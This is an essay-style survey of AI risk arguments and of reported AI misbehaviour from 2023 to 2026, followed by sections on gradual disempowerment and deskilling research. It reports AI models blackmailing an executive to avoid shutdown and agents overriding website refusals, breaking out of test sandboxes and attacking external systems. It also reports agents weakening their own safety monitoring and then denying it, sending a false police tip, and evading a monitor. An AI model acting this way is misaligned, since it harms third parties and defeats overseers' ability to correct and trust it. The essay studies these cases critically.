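Another reader suggested telling the machine to make ten paperclips without killing anyone or disturbing the world. He argued that anyone who could specify "ten paperclips" ought to be able to specify the rest too. This was optimistic in 2014, when it was far easier to program a machine to count paperclips than to recognise a disturbance. It seems more reasonable now that language models can interpret ordinary instructions, although later tests of real systems showed that a system can interpret an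 instruction correctly and still not follow it.

Goals need not be fixed either. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley analysed a machine that is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose it has a plan with an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the machine waits for the owner, who approves a good plan and switches the machine off to stop a bad one, the average rises to 8. So this machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the machine becomes more certain, and it can disappear if the owner often makes mistakes. The result shows that whether a machine resists shutdown depends on its design. Omohundro had made a stronger claim in his talk, that almost every sufficiently powerful system will resist.

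### An apocalypse in scientific language?

The American scholar of religion Robert Geraci was more interested in why people found such forecasts attractive. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he argued that popular books on AI by writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil repeat the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The writers feel trapped in a world of ageing bodies and limited minds. They expect a new world to replace it soon and people to enter that world in purified bodies, which in the AI version are machines that hold copies of their minds.

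Bostrom's 2003 paper fits this description fairly well. He expected a superintelligence to be able to eliminate ageing, upload minds and revive people whose bodies had been frozen. He thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. He concluded that the safest course seemed to be to build it as soon as possible, with great care, partly because it could protect people from other dangerous technologies. Good had taken a similar position in 1965.

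A forecast can resemble a religious story and still be true. A nuclear war would also end the existing world suddenly, and the resemblance doesn't make it impossible. Gary North's predictions for the year 2000 had much the same structure, and people know they were wrong because the electricity stayed on. Geraci's comparison is a good reason to be suspicious of the parts that believers might want to be true, such as that the change will be sudden and will happen in their own lifetimes, but it has little bearing on whether a chess robot would try to stop people from unplugging it.

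### Christiano's two failures

In Bostrom's most alarming scenario, one machine becomes far more powerful than everybody else. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought failure would probably not happen this way. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a two-part failure in a world that uses AI almost everywhere.

The first part begins with the fact that trial and error works only for goals people can measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work, but there is no quick test for whether they have helped Bob decide if Alice would make the society he wants. Similarly, reducing reported crimes is easier than reducing actual crimes. Machine learning makes people much better at achieving goals they can measure and helps less with goals they can't.

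For a while, what is measured and what people want go together, and people get richer. Then the two diverge. Police systems learn to create a false sense of security and suppress complaints. Investors own increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has changed something. People notice some of these problems and improve the measurements, until this work becomes too complicated for human reasoning and they hand it over to machines as well. Countries that try to slow down fall behind. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

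He admitted that the early stages look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. They also resemble reverse adaptation, Winner's term for fitting ends to means. The argument is weak where it assumes that AI will always help more with measurable goals than with other goals. If AI also becomes good at explaining its advice and exposing manipulation, people might keep up for much longer.

The second part returns to conflict. Training keeps whichever systems score well. These include systems that do what their makers want, but also systems that seek influence for themselves, because scoring well gets people to rely on them. Rewarding systems that seem "nice and straightforward" makes seeming nice the best strategy for both kinds. Christiano wrote that he did not know how often influence-seeking systems would appear, but thought it very plausible that they would appear by default.

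At first the influence-seeking systems provide useful services, give sensible advice and earn money for their owners, while people hand over more of the economy, the police and the army. Eventually society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. From then on, the influence-seeking systems have less to gain from cooperating. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes a few to go wrong, which adds to the shock and causes others to fail. Christiano called this "going out with a bang". He also described a quieter version, in which generals give an order and the automated army ignores it.

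Vacca had described nearly the same cascade in 1971, but when his systems failed, nothing was left running that might oppose the survivors. Christiano thought the catastrophe he described might at first be hard to tell from an ordinary breakdown, but that afterwards people would face powerful systems they could probably not get rid of.

The two traditions meet in this story because people lose the ability to switch the machines off safely. Early on, they would be better off turning off the influence-seeking systems. Later, they need those systems for food, money and defence, so turning them off would be a disaster and leaving them on might be one too. Skynet has to win a battle against a society that can manage without it, while these systems only have to stay in use until society depends on them. Christiano saw no way for people to withstand such a failure without a large effort to reduce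 their dependence on machines, which might itself be very expensive.

How likely this is depends mostly on the second part, which had little direct evidence in 2019. Christiano did not treat disaster as certain. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI with human intentions made the future perhaps 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, and that the worst kind of failure would destroy nearly all of the future's value. He had also noticed that governments might not pay for serious precautions until a fairly large accident frightened them, and that if engineers were good at catching small failures early, no such accident might happen before one from which people could not recover.

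## AI systems acting against instructions, 2023 to 2026

Small failures did come first, and by the autumn of 2026 AI companies had published reports of more than twenty. In many of them, an *AI agent* (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal by itself) got round a restriction to finish its task. When Christiano wrote in 2019, the fear of hostile machines still rested mostly on novels and thought experiments. Public statements of the fear followed over the next few years, then laboratory tests, and finally reports of what agents had done to other people's computers.

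### One sentence about extinction

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent prose, in November 2022, and within months millions of people were using it. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The first few hundred signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had done much of the early work on modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

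The sentence gives no cause, date or probability. People could sign it whether they feared a rebellious superintelligence or terrorists using AI to design a virus, so it is poor evidence of which argument the signatories believed. But the people building the most advanced systems were now saying in public that such systems might kill everybody, whereas Samuel, at IBM, had spent twenty years denying that his machines threatened anyone.

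### Sweeteners and slow adoption

Yudkowsky went much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). They begin with how companies make modern AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, rather than writing its rules, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will aim at in new circumstances.

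Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food and so gave people a taste for sweetness. People then invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might pursue something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if such an AI were far more intelligent than people, it would have no reason to keep them alive and could easily overpower them.

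In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the makers may ask the machine for exactly the right thing and still not get it, whereas in Bostrom's paperclip story somebody gives the machine the wrong goal. The book also tells a story about an AI called Sable, which secretly spreads a disease that causes cancers. The survivors hand over more and more computers because they need AI to find treatments, so the hostile machine gains power by making people depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty banning the development of such systems, enforced if necessary by attacks on data centres.

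The comparison with evolution explains how training could give an AI system preferences its developers didn't intend. It is less convincing as proof that this must happen, because engineers can examine and correct a system during training, and natural selection had no equivalent. It also doesn't establish that an unintended preference would be limitless, since most people who like sweeteners still eat ordinary meals.

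Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put the opposing case in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expected AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly, because organisations take decades to rearrange their work around a new technology. They thought a machine that took its instructions as literally as the paperclip-maker would fail at small jobs, so nobody would put it in charge of large ones. They accepted that a system might deceive its testers, but regarded this as an engineering problem and recommended ordinary precautions, such as limiting the system's access to what it needs, monitoring it and installing fail-safes.

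The main disagreement is about whether a system's good behaviour on small jobs is evidence of how it would behave on large ones. Bostrom argued in 2014 that it might not be. Narayanan and Kapoor already look too cautious about speed, at least within AI companies. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice about access looks sounder, because several of the incidents of 2026 began with an agent that could reach the internet when its testers thought it could not.

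### Blackmail in an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from several companies. "Misalignment" means that an AI system does something other than what its makers intend. In the best-known experiment, researchers gave each model control of an email account at an invented firm and told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model could learn from the emails that an executive was going to shut it down at five that afternoon and replace it with a system that had different aims. Other emails revealed that the executive was having an affair.

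The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often the model threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of aims, the models almost never misbehaved. Direct instructions against such behaviour made blackmail much less common but did not eliminate it. In a more extreme version of the scenario, many models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

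The models expressed no hatred in their written reasoning. They often described blackmail as the best way to keep running and so achieve their goal, much as Omohundro's chess robot would resist being unplugged. But some models also used blackmail when their replacement would have had the same goal. Omohundro's argument does not predict this, because the replacement would have pursued the goal anyway.

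Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. As Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, points out, the researchers deliberately left the models few alternatives, and the rates do not describe everyday use. Almost every email mattered to the plot, as in a short detective story. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared work on scheming AI to the experiments of the 1970s on teaching language to apes. In both, they argued, researchers had leaned on striking anecdotes and been too quick to see human motives. Companies may also gain from dramatic results. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) raised that question about a later test, in which Claude kept reporting a safety problem after a simulated Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief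 executive, told it to stop. (The lead researcher replied that the test still exposed serious gaps in control and accountability.)

The experiments are good evidence that these models were capable of blackmail without anyone asking for it, but almost no evidence of how often they would do it at work. Like car crash tests, they used rare conditions to learn what can happen. A model that is "only playing a part" can still do harm if the part includes sending real emails.

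Models can recognise tests. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to state whether it was in a test or a real situation, it used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs it called real and 6.5 per cent of those it called tests. By October 2025, Anthropic did not trust a later model's results on such scenarios because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. A low rate of misbehaviour may therefore mean that a model has improved or that it has recognised the test.

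O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models*, written soon after the first tests, noted that nobody seemed to have seen such behaviour outside research. It reported the usual explanation, that models have conflicting instructions, which is also how Clarke explained HAL's behaviour. A follow-up study in the summer of 2026 found other kinds of misbehaviour, also in simulations. Exame reports that in one scenario Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 19 of 20 runs and concealed them in 11. The researchers warned that twenty runs of a scenario chosen to find faults could not be used to rank models.

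### Stories in the training data

Anthropic later gave a different explanation, saying that the blackmail originally came from internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports. A language model first learns to predict the next words in a huge amount of text, including novels, film summaries and arguments about dangerous AI. Engineers then train it to be a helpful assistant. If its situation resembles the start of a story about a computer facing shutdown, the model may continue the way such stories usually do. This would account for blackmail that serves no goal, because a computer in a film fights to survive whether or not its successor would do the job just as well.

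On this view, *Colossus*, *2001*, *The Terminator* and the warnings of Omohundro and Yudkowsky shaped what people expected of machines and also became part of what the machines learned.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports tests of some remedies on older Claude models. Training a model on stories about AIs behaving well, or on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced its misbehaviour. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of invented dilemmas. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases resembling the test, its score on that test improved but its results on separate audits did not. That is evidence that the stories taught something more general than how to pass the test. But Anthropic cautioned that models might know the original blackmail test from their training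 data, and that good results on it did not guarantee safety elsewhere.

Kutasov's experiments do not show that stories of evil AI cause harm, since good stories might help even if something else caused the problem. Tice and colleagues tested this more directly in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained several small language models from scratch and varied how much text about AI the training data included. Adding documents about AI behaving badly made the models choose bad actions noticeably more often. Adding documents about AI behaving well cut the rate of bad choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training as an assistant weakened both effects without removing them.

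Stories of evil AI probably make AI somewhat worse, at least when small models answer questions about what they would do. This is a poor reason to stop writing them. Developers choose the training data and can add better examples, and without the warnings in these stories, people might build more dangerous machines.

### Real computers in 2026

The idea of villainous computers less obviously explains what agents did outside simulations. On 18 June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. A statistics website belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests. The agent got round the restrictions and read non-public information, including aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence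 that the agent had reached patient records.

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). This describes over-persistence well. The agent kept looking for the answer to a harmless question after the website had refused to give it. Nothing published suggests that it was trying to damage Medicare, but "error" is too mild a word because the refusals were clear.

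By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, some of which are harder to classify. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the company's agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other agents hijacked a German wiki and used it as a message board, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI calls the wiki case an instance of misalignment in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Agents that leave one another messages recall Colossus and Guardian, but communicating is not in itself hostile, and people who share a task also leave each other notes.

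OpenAI described the two most troubling cases on 20 October. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Persistence could explain why the agents weakened the monitoring, but it explains the denial less well, although language models also make false statements by mistake.

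On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left one open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic at first treated the intrusions mainly as operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the targets as simulated. It later changed this view, under which the models had made errors, but only after the people who set up the exercises had made one.

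In September Anthropic published a closer analysis, which added a fourth incident and withdrew that interpretation. Researchers restarted the most serious run, by a model called Claude Mythos 5, from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped soon after concluding that its targets were real, but carried on in most reruns. Anthropic identified "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", the latter meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence.

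The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

On 9 October Anthropic reported more cases, which it considered much less serious. During tests and internal use, Claude had exploited a flaw in a university's server, submitted forms it should not have and reached public data without paying the required fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic attributed most of this to persistence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A few cases look more like mistakes. One model, told to stop before the final step of a form, submitted it several times because it expected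 another page asking for confirmation.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and on one of them it wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page described no suspect. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text for a form and not trying to deceive anyone. The tip could have misled detectives, but the police marked it as spam and never forwarded it to their crime centre.

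Most of these cases show an agent that treated an obstacle as part of the problem to solve, and a few show a misunderstanding. None clearly shows hostility. The idea of a wrongly specified goal doesn't fit exactly either, because the agents pursued goals the testers wanted but gave too little weight to the testers' other wishes, such as leaving strangers' computers alone. This is fairly close to what Wiener and Bostrom warned about, but on a much smaller scale and without the agents resisting shutdown. No agent is known to have resisted when Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records.

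People were slow to shut the systems down because they did not know there was anything to stop. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened and told the Australian government 30 days later, through a public mailbox, according to dates in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the police tip. The actions ended within hours or days, but the records went unread for weeks. On the day of Anthropic's October report, American officials said they would require AI companies to notify the organisations affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

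The companies' explanations warrant caution, partly because the companies are judging themselves. It is also hard to tell hostility, persistence and error apart, because the distinction depends on what was going on inside the model, and the model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to that. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed it because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. A model hiding a hostile aim might leave equally innocent reasoning behind.

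### Safe because too weak

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", the Japanese technology site ITmedia reported. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI, reviewed the company's reasoning in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

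The review was limited because it relied on Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic had the right to veto it, although the company removed nothing. Its reasoning still matters more than its verdict, because if the risk is low only because the models lack certain abilities, rather than because the safeguards are sound, it may rise as the models improve. In November METR estimated, from internal data, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's own help with the research was probably the main reason. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, includes METR's caveat that the increase may not extend to messier work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July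 models to be low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Asking for a slower pace

In an essay of 12 September, Amodei had already asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed laws to bring this about, though he opposed a general pause. Leading companies would have to assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside their offices. Governments could block a dangerous training run. A company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

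This can seem inconsistent, since METR's figures show his own company speeding up as he wrote, but no firm wants to hold back alone, as Donald Michael pointed out in 1962. A law that binds every company is the obvious solution, though it works only in countries that pass it.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to accept that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

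Few people would object to the principle of human control, and the incidents of 2026 formally met it throughout, since someone could have stopped each agent. In the Medicare case, the parts of Burnham's plan on disclosure and outside checks would have made more difference than that principle.

### Who gains from stories of doom?

Critics suspect that frightening forecasts are good for business. An investor may conclude that a machine powerful enough to end the world must be worth a great deal, and strict rules may burden small competitors more than large companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to control its own regulation. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) suggests that business motives may lie behind much of the talk about human-level AI. He also argues that when people describe AI systems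 as independent agents, they lose sight of the companies that build and use them. Joseph Weizenbaum, after whom Rehak's institute in Berlin is named, made a similar complaint about people who blamed the computer.

Rehak's second point is better. Like Samuel, he holds that a program has no intentions of its own, but one can dispute that without excusing anybody. "The agent scaled the fence" puts less blame on OpenAI than "OpenAI's test broke into a government website", though both describe the same event. Australia set up a task force to examine, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime.

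There is some evidence against the charge of self-interest. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, Amodei listed steps that had cost Anthropic money. They included delaying the general release of its strongest models from February to June 2026, and biological safeguards strict enough to annoy paying scientists. Mowshowitz accepted that the costs were real but thought that other considerations had forced the company to act in several cases. It is harder to accuse people of self-interest when they leave the industry to give warnings. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he thought the companies were not nearly careful enough, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban the industry's most ambitious work altogether, so their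 warnings are hard to explain as advertising for it.

A company's interests also depend on which danger people are discussing. Talk of a future superintelligence makes its products sound powerful, while news of a recent intrusion makes them sound badly supervised. When Claude's intrusions became public, Anthropic wrote to Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It did not present them as a sign of dangerous power, and it later had to back away from the letter.

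## Reliance, skill loss and outages, 2023 to 2026

The AI agents that got into other people's computers in 2026 went further than their users wanted. Some researchers worry more about AI that does what its users want, because people may hand it so much work that they lose influence over their economies and governments. Others have tested whether people who use AI lose skills. Several large breakdowns in 2024 and 2025 showed how people manage when computers or power grids stop.

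### Why institutions serve people

Samuel Butler expected his machines to treat people kindly because they needed people to feed and repair them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply much the same reasoning to institutions and ask what happens when the need ends. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
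2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas, so they cannot neglect people for long.
3. AI that does these jobs better or more cheaply removes the need for people. Firms and countries that keep people in the jobs lose ground to rivals that do not.
4. Some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment, and AI will be better at supplying them.
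5. As people lose influence over one institution, they find it harder to defend their influence over the others.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and some may be unable to feed themselves.

About 60 per cent of American output goes to pay for labour, and about 70 per cent is consumer spending. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, most people would have much less to spend, and firms would have less reason to supply them.

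A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to listen to them less. These states are the best real evidence for the argument because they show what can happen when a government stops needing most of its people. The parallel is only partial, because even an oil state needs human police.

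Their account of culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruins its followers usually declines with them, but if AI systems could spread it among themselves and to people, it might survive however much harm it did.

The fifth step is that the usual safeguards might not help. If people lost their wages, the state could give them an income from taxes on AI companies, as the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution proposed in a different form in 1964. They would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. The companies could also spend some of their growing wealth on influencing the government and public opinion.

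In this account, no machine has to want power. Paul Christiano's 2019 "whimper" scenario was similar, but its machines pursued poor measures of what people wanted, whereas here each AI system may do just what its owner asks. Switching the machines off early in the process would be somewhat inconvenient, but doing so later would be ruinous because they would by then be running the farms and hospitals.

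A related idea is *enfeeblement*, a term that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, used in a 2022 paper with Mantas Mazeika. They warned that people might delegate so many important tasks to machines that they lose the know-how to govern themselves, and compared the result to *WALL-E*. Enfeeblement is a loss of ability, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen to capable people whose work is no longer needed, such as skilled engineers whom nobody will hire. But the two would probably go together, because people seldom keep up skills that nobody pays for.

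### Would everyone lose power?

The most detailed objection is that people would still own capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, governments can tax them.

Suppose that wages make up 60 of every 100 dollars of income, and that the other 40 go to the one person in ten who owns all the capital. If AI takes over all the work, wages fall to zero and the owners receive the whole 100. Total human income is unchanged, but nine people in ten have lost all of theirs. The objection therefore counts against the claim that humanity as a whole would become poor, but not against the claim that most people would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this, and concludes that the convincing versions of the argument either need AI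 systems that do not do what people intend or end with a few people holding most of the power. It is hard to see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would lose control if they had honest and very capable AI advisers to warn them. The notes put the chance of everybody losing power despite such advisers at about a tenth of the chance of the other disasters.

One answer is that legal ownership protects people only if the state enforces it. Somebody who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, but in a fully automated economy they could not. Another is that people can keep a title long after losing the power that went with it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave the example of English monarchs, who once owned nearly everything and now have very little freedom to act.

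The example supports Duvenaud less than it seems to, because English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament fought Charles I and had him beheaded, and James II fled from an invading army. Later monarchs gave way more quietly, probably with those cases in mind. This history suggests that people with power fight to keep it rather than gradually let it go, though the fight may be bad for everyone else.

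Jedlička (2026) makes the related argument, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out movements, conflicts and changes of mind that could slow AI down or redirect it. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not simply notice and stop. They answer that companies and states would have growing reasons and means to overcome resistance. But they do not estimate how strong the resistance would be, and without an estimate nobody can say which side would win. Jedlička also expects that resistance could itself bring serious conflict, so the objection is only partly reassuring.

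Giving decisions to AI may not be a loss at all. People already defer to doctors and accountants without feeling oppressed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, treats deference as disempowering only if it leads people to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that are not really their own. That seems the right test for one person with one adviser, but it is harder to apply to a government, whose citizens may disagree about what they want.

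Finally, a slow problem gives people time to respond. But as Donald Michael pointed out in 1962, by the time people trace a harm to its cause, going back may cost too much. On balance, the argument is fairly persuasive about how most people could lose influence to those who own the machines, an outcome closer to the one in *Dune* than to Butler's. It is much weaker as a forecast that everyone will lose influence. Either outcome requires AI to replace most human labour, which had not happened by the end of 2026.

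### Doctors without the computer

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people lose skills when they mostly watch a machine work. For a long time there was little direct evidence on whether AI had this effect. In 2025 researchers in Poland and elsewhere published a study of the question in doctors who perform colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a small camera. The doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and in many trials it has helped doctors find more adenomas.

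Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021. Afterwards the software was on for some examinations and off for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had on average nearly 28 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

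Such a large drop in so short a time among such experienced doctors is a reason to look for other explanations. The researchers did not randomly assign the "before" and "after" patients, who differed in sex and other ways. The drop remained after they adjusted for these differences, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thought there were probably others. Zhou also noted that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. They may have been more hurried in the second period, which included 1,382 colonoscopies (734 of them with AI), compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against blaming the software alone (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

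A better-designed trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

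| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with the software. They seemed to keep part of this gain, but that part disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. The experienced doctors' results changed little at any stage. The figures cannot rule out a small loss of skill, but they are hard to reconcile with one as large as the Polish researchers' best estimate. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, so the result for that group is less certain.

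Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival groups of researchers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among doctors in only one study, the Polish one. A journal comment, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, found "a reassuring signal" in separate research by Okumura and colleagues. The Polish result is therefore a reasonable warning, but the effect is not yet established.

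Even if the Polish finding is correct, hospitals should not necessarily give up the software. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 per cent when they didn't. If both sets of figures held, patients would do better while the software was on but worse whenever it was off. A hospital would then have to make sure that the software rarely failed or that its doctors regularly worked without it.

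### Learning with an answer machine

The doctors in Poland and Norway already knew how to do the job or had at least some practice at it. Students and new employees may never learn to do a task if a machine does it for them from the start. Bainbridge had this worry about the second generation of operators.

The best-known experiment on this is reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). It involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at one Turkish school, over four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than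 those without AI, but did 17 per cent worse on the test that followed, taken without AI. Those with the hint-giving version solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

Hints removed the harm but did not improve test results, despite the large improvement in practice. For both groups, practice results were a poor guide to test results.

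Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found an effect after only 10 to 15 minutes. In their first experiment, adults solved fractions with or without an AI assistant, and the researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI got 57 per cent right, compared with 74 per cent for the others. The AI users also skipped more problems. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by asking it for the answers. A second experiment tested participants beforehand to avoid this problem. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was not statistically significant.

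The smaller gap is more reliable, and it has a fairly ordinary explanation: one group had just spent ten minutes doing fractions, and many in the other had not. They missed a chance to practise, but may not have lost any ability for good. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern over a much longer period on a commercial mathematics platform, where students spent less time on problems and learned less from them after ChatGPT appeared. Students were not assigned to use AI, so the study is weaker evidence about causes but closer to ordinary life.

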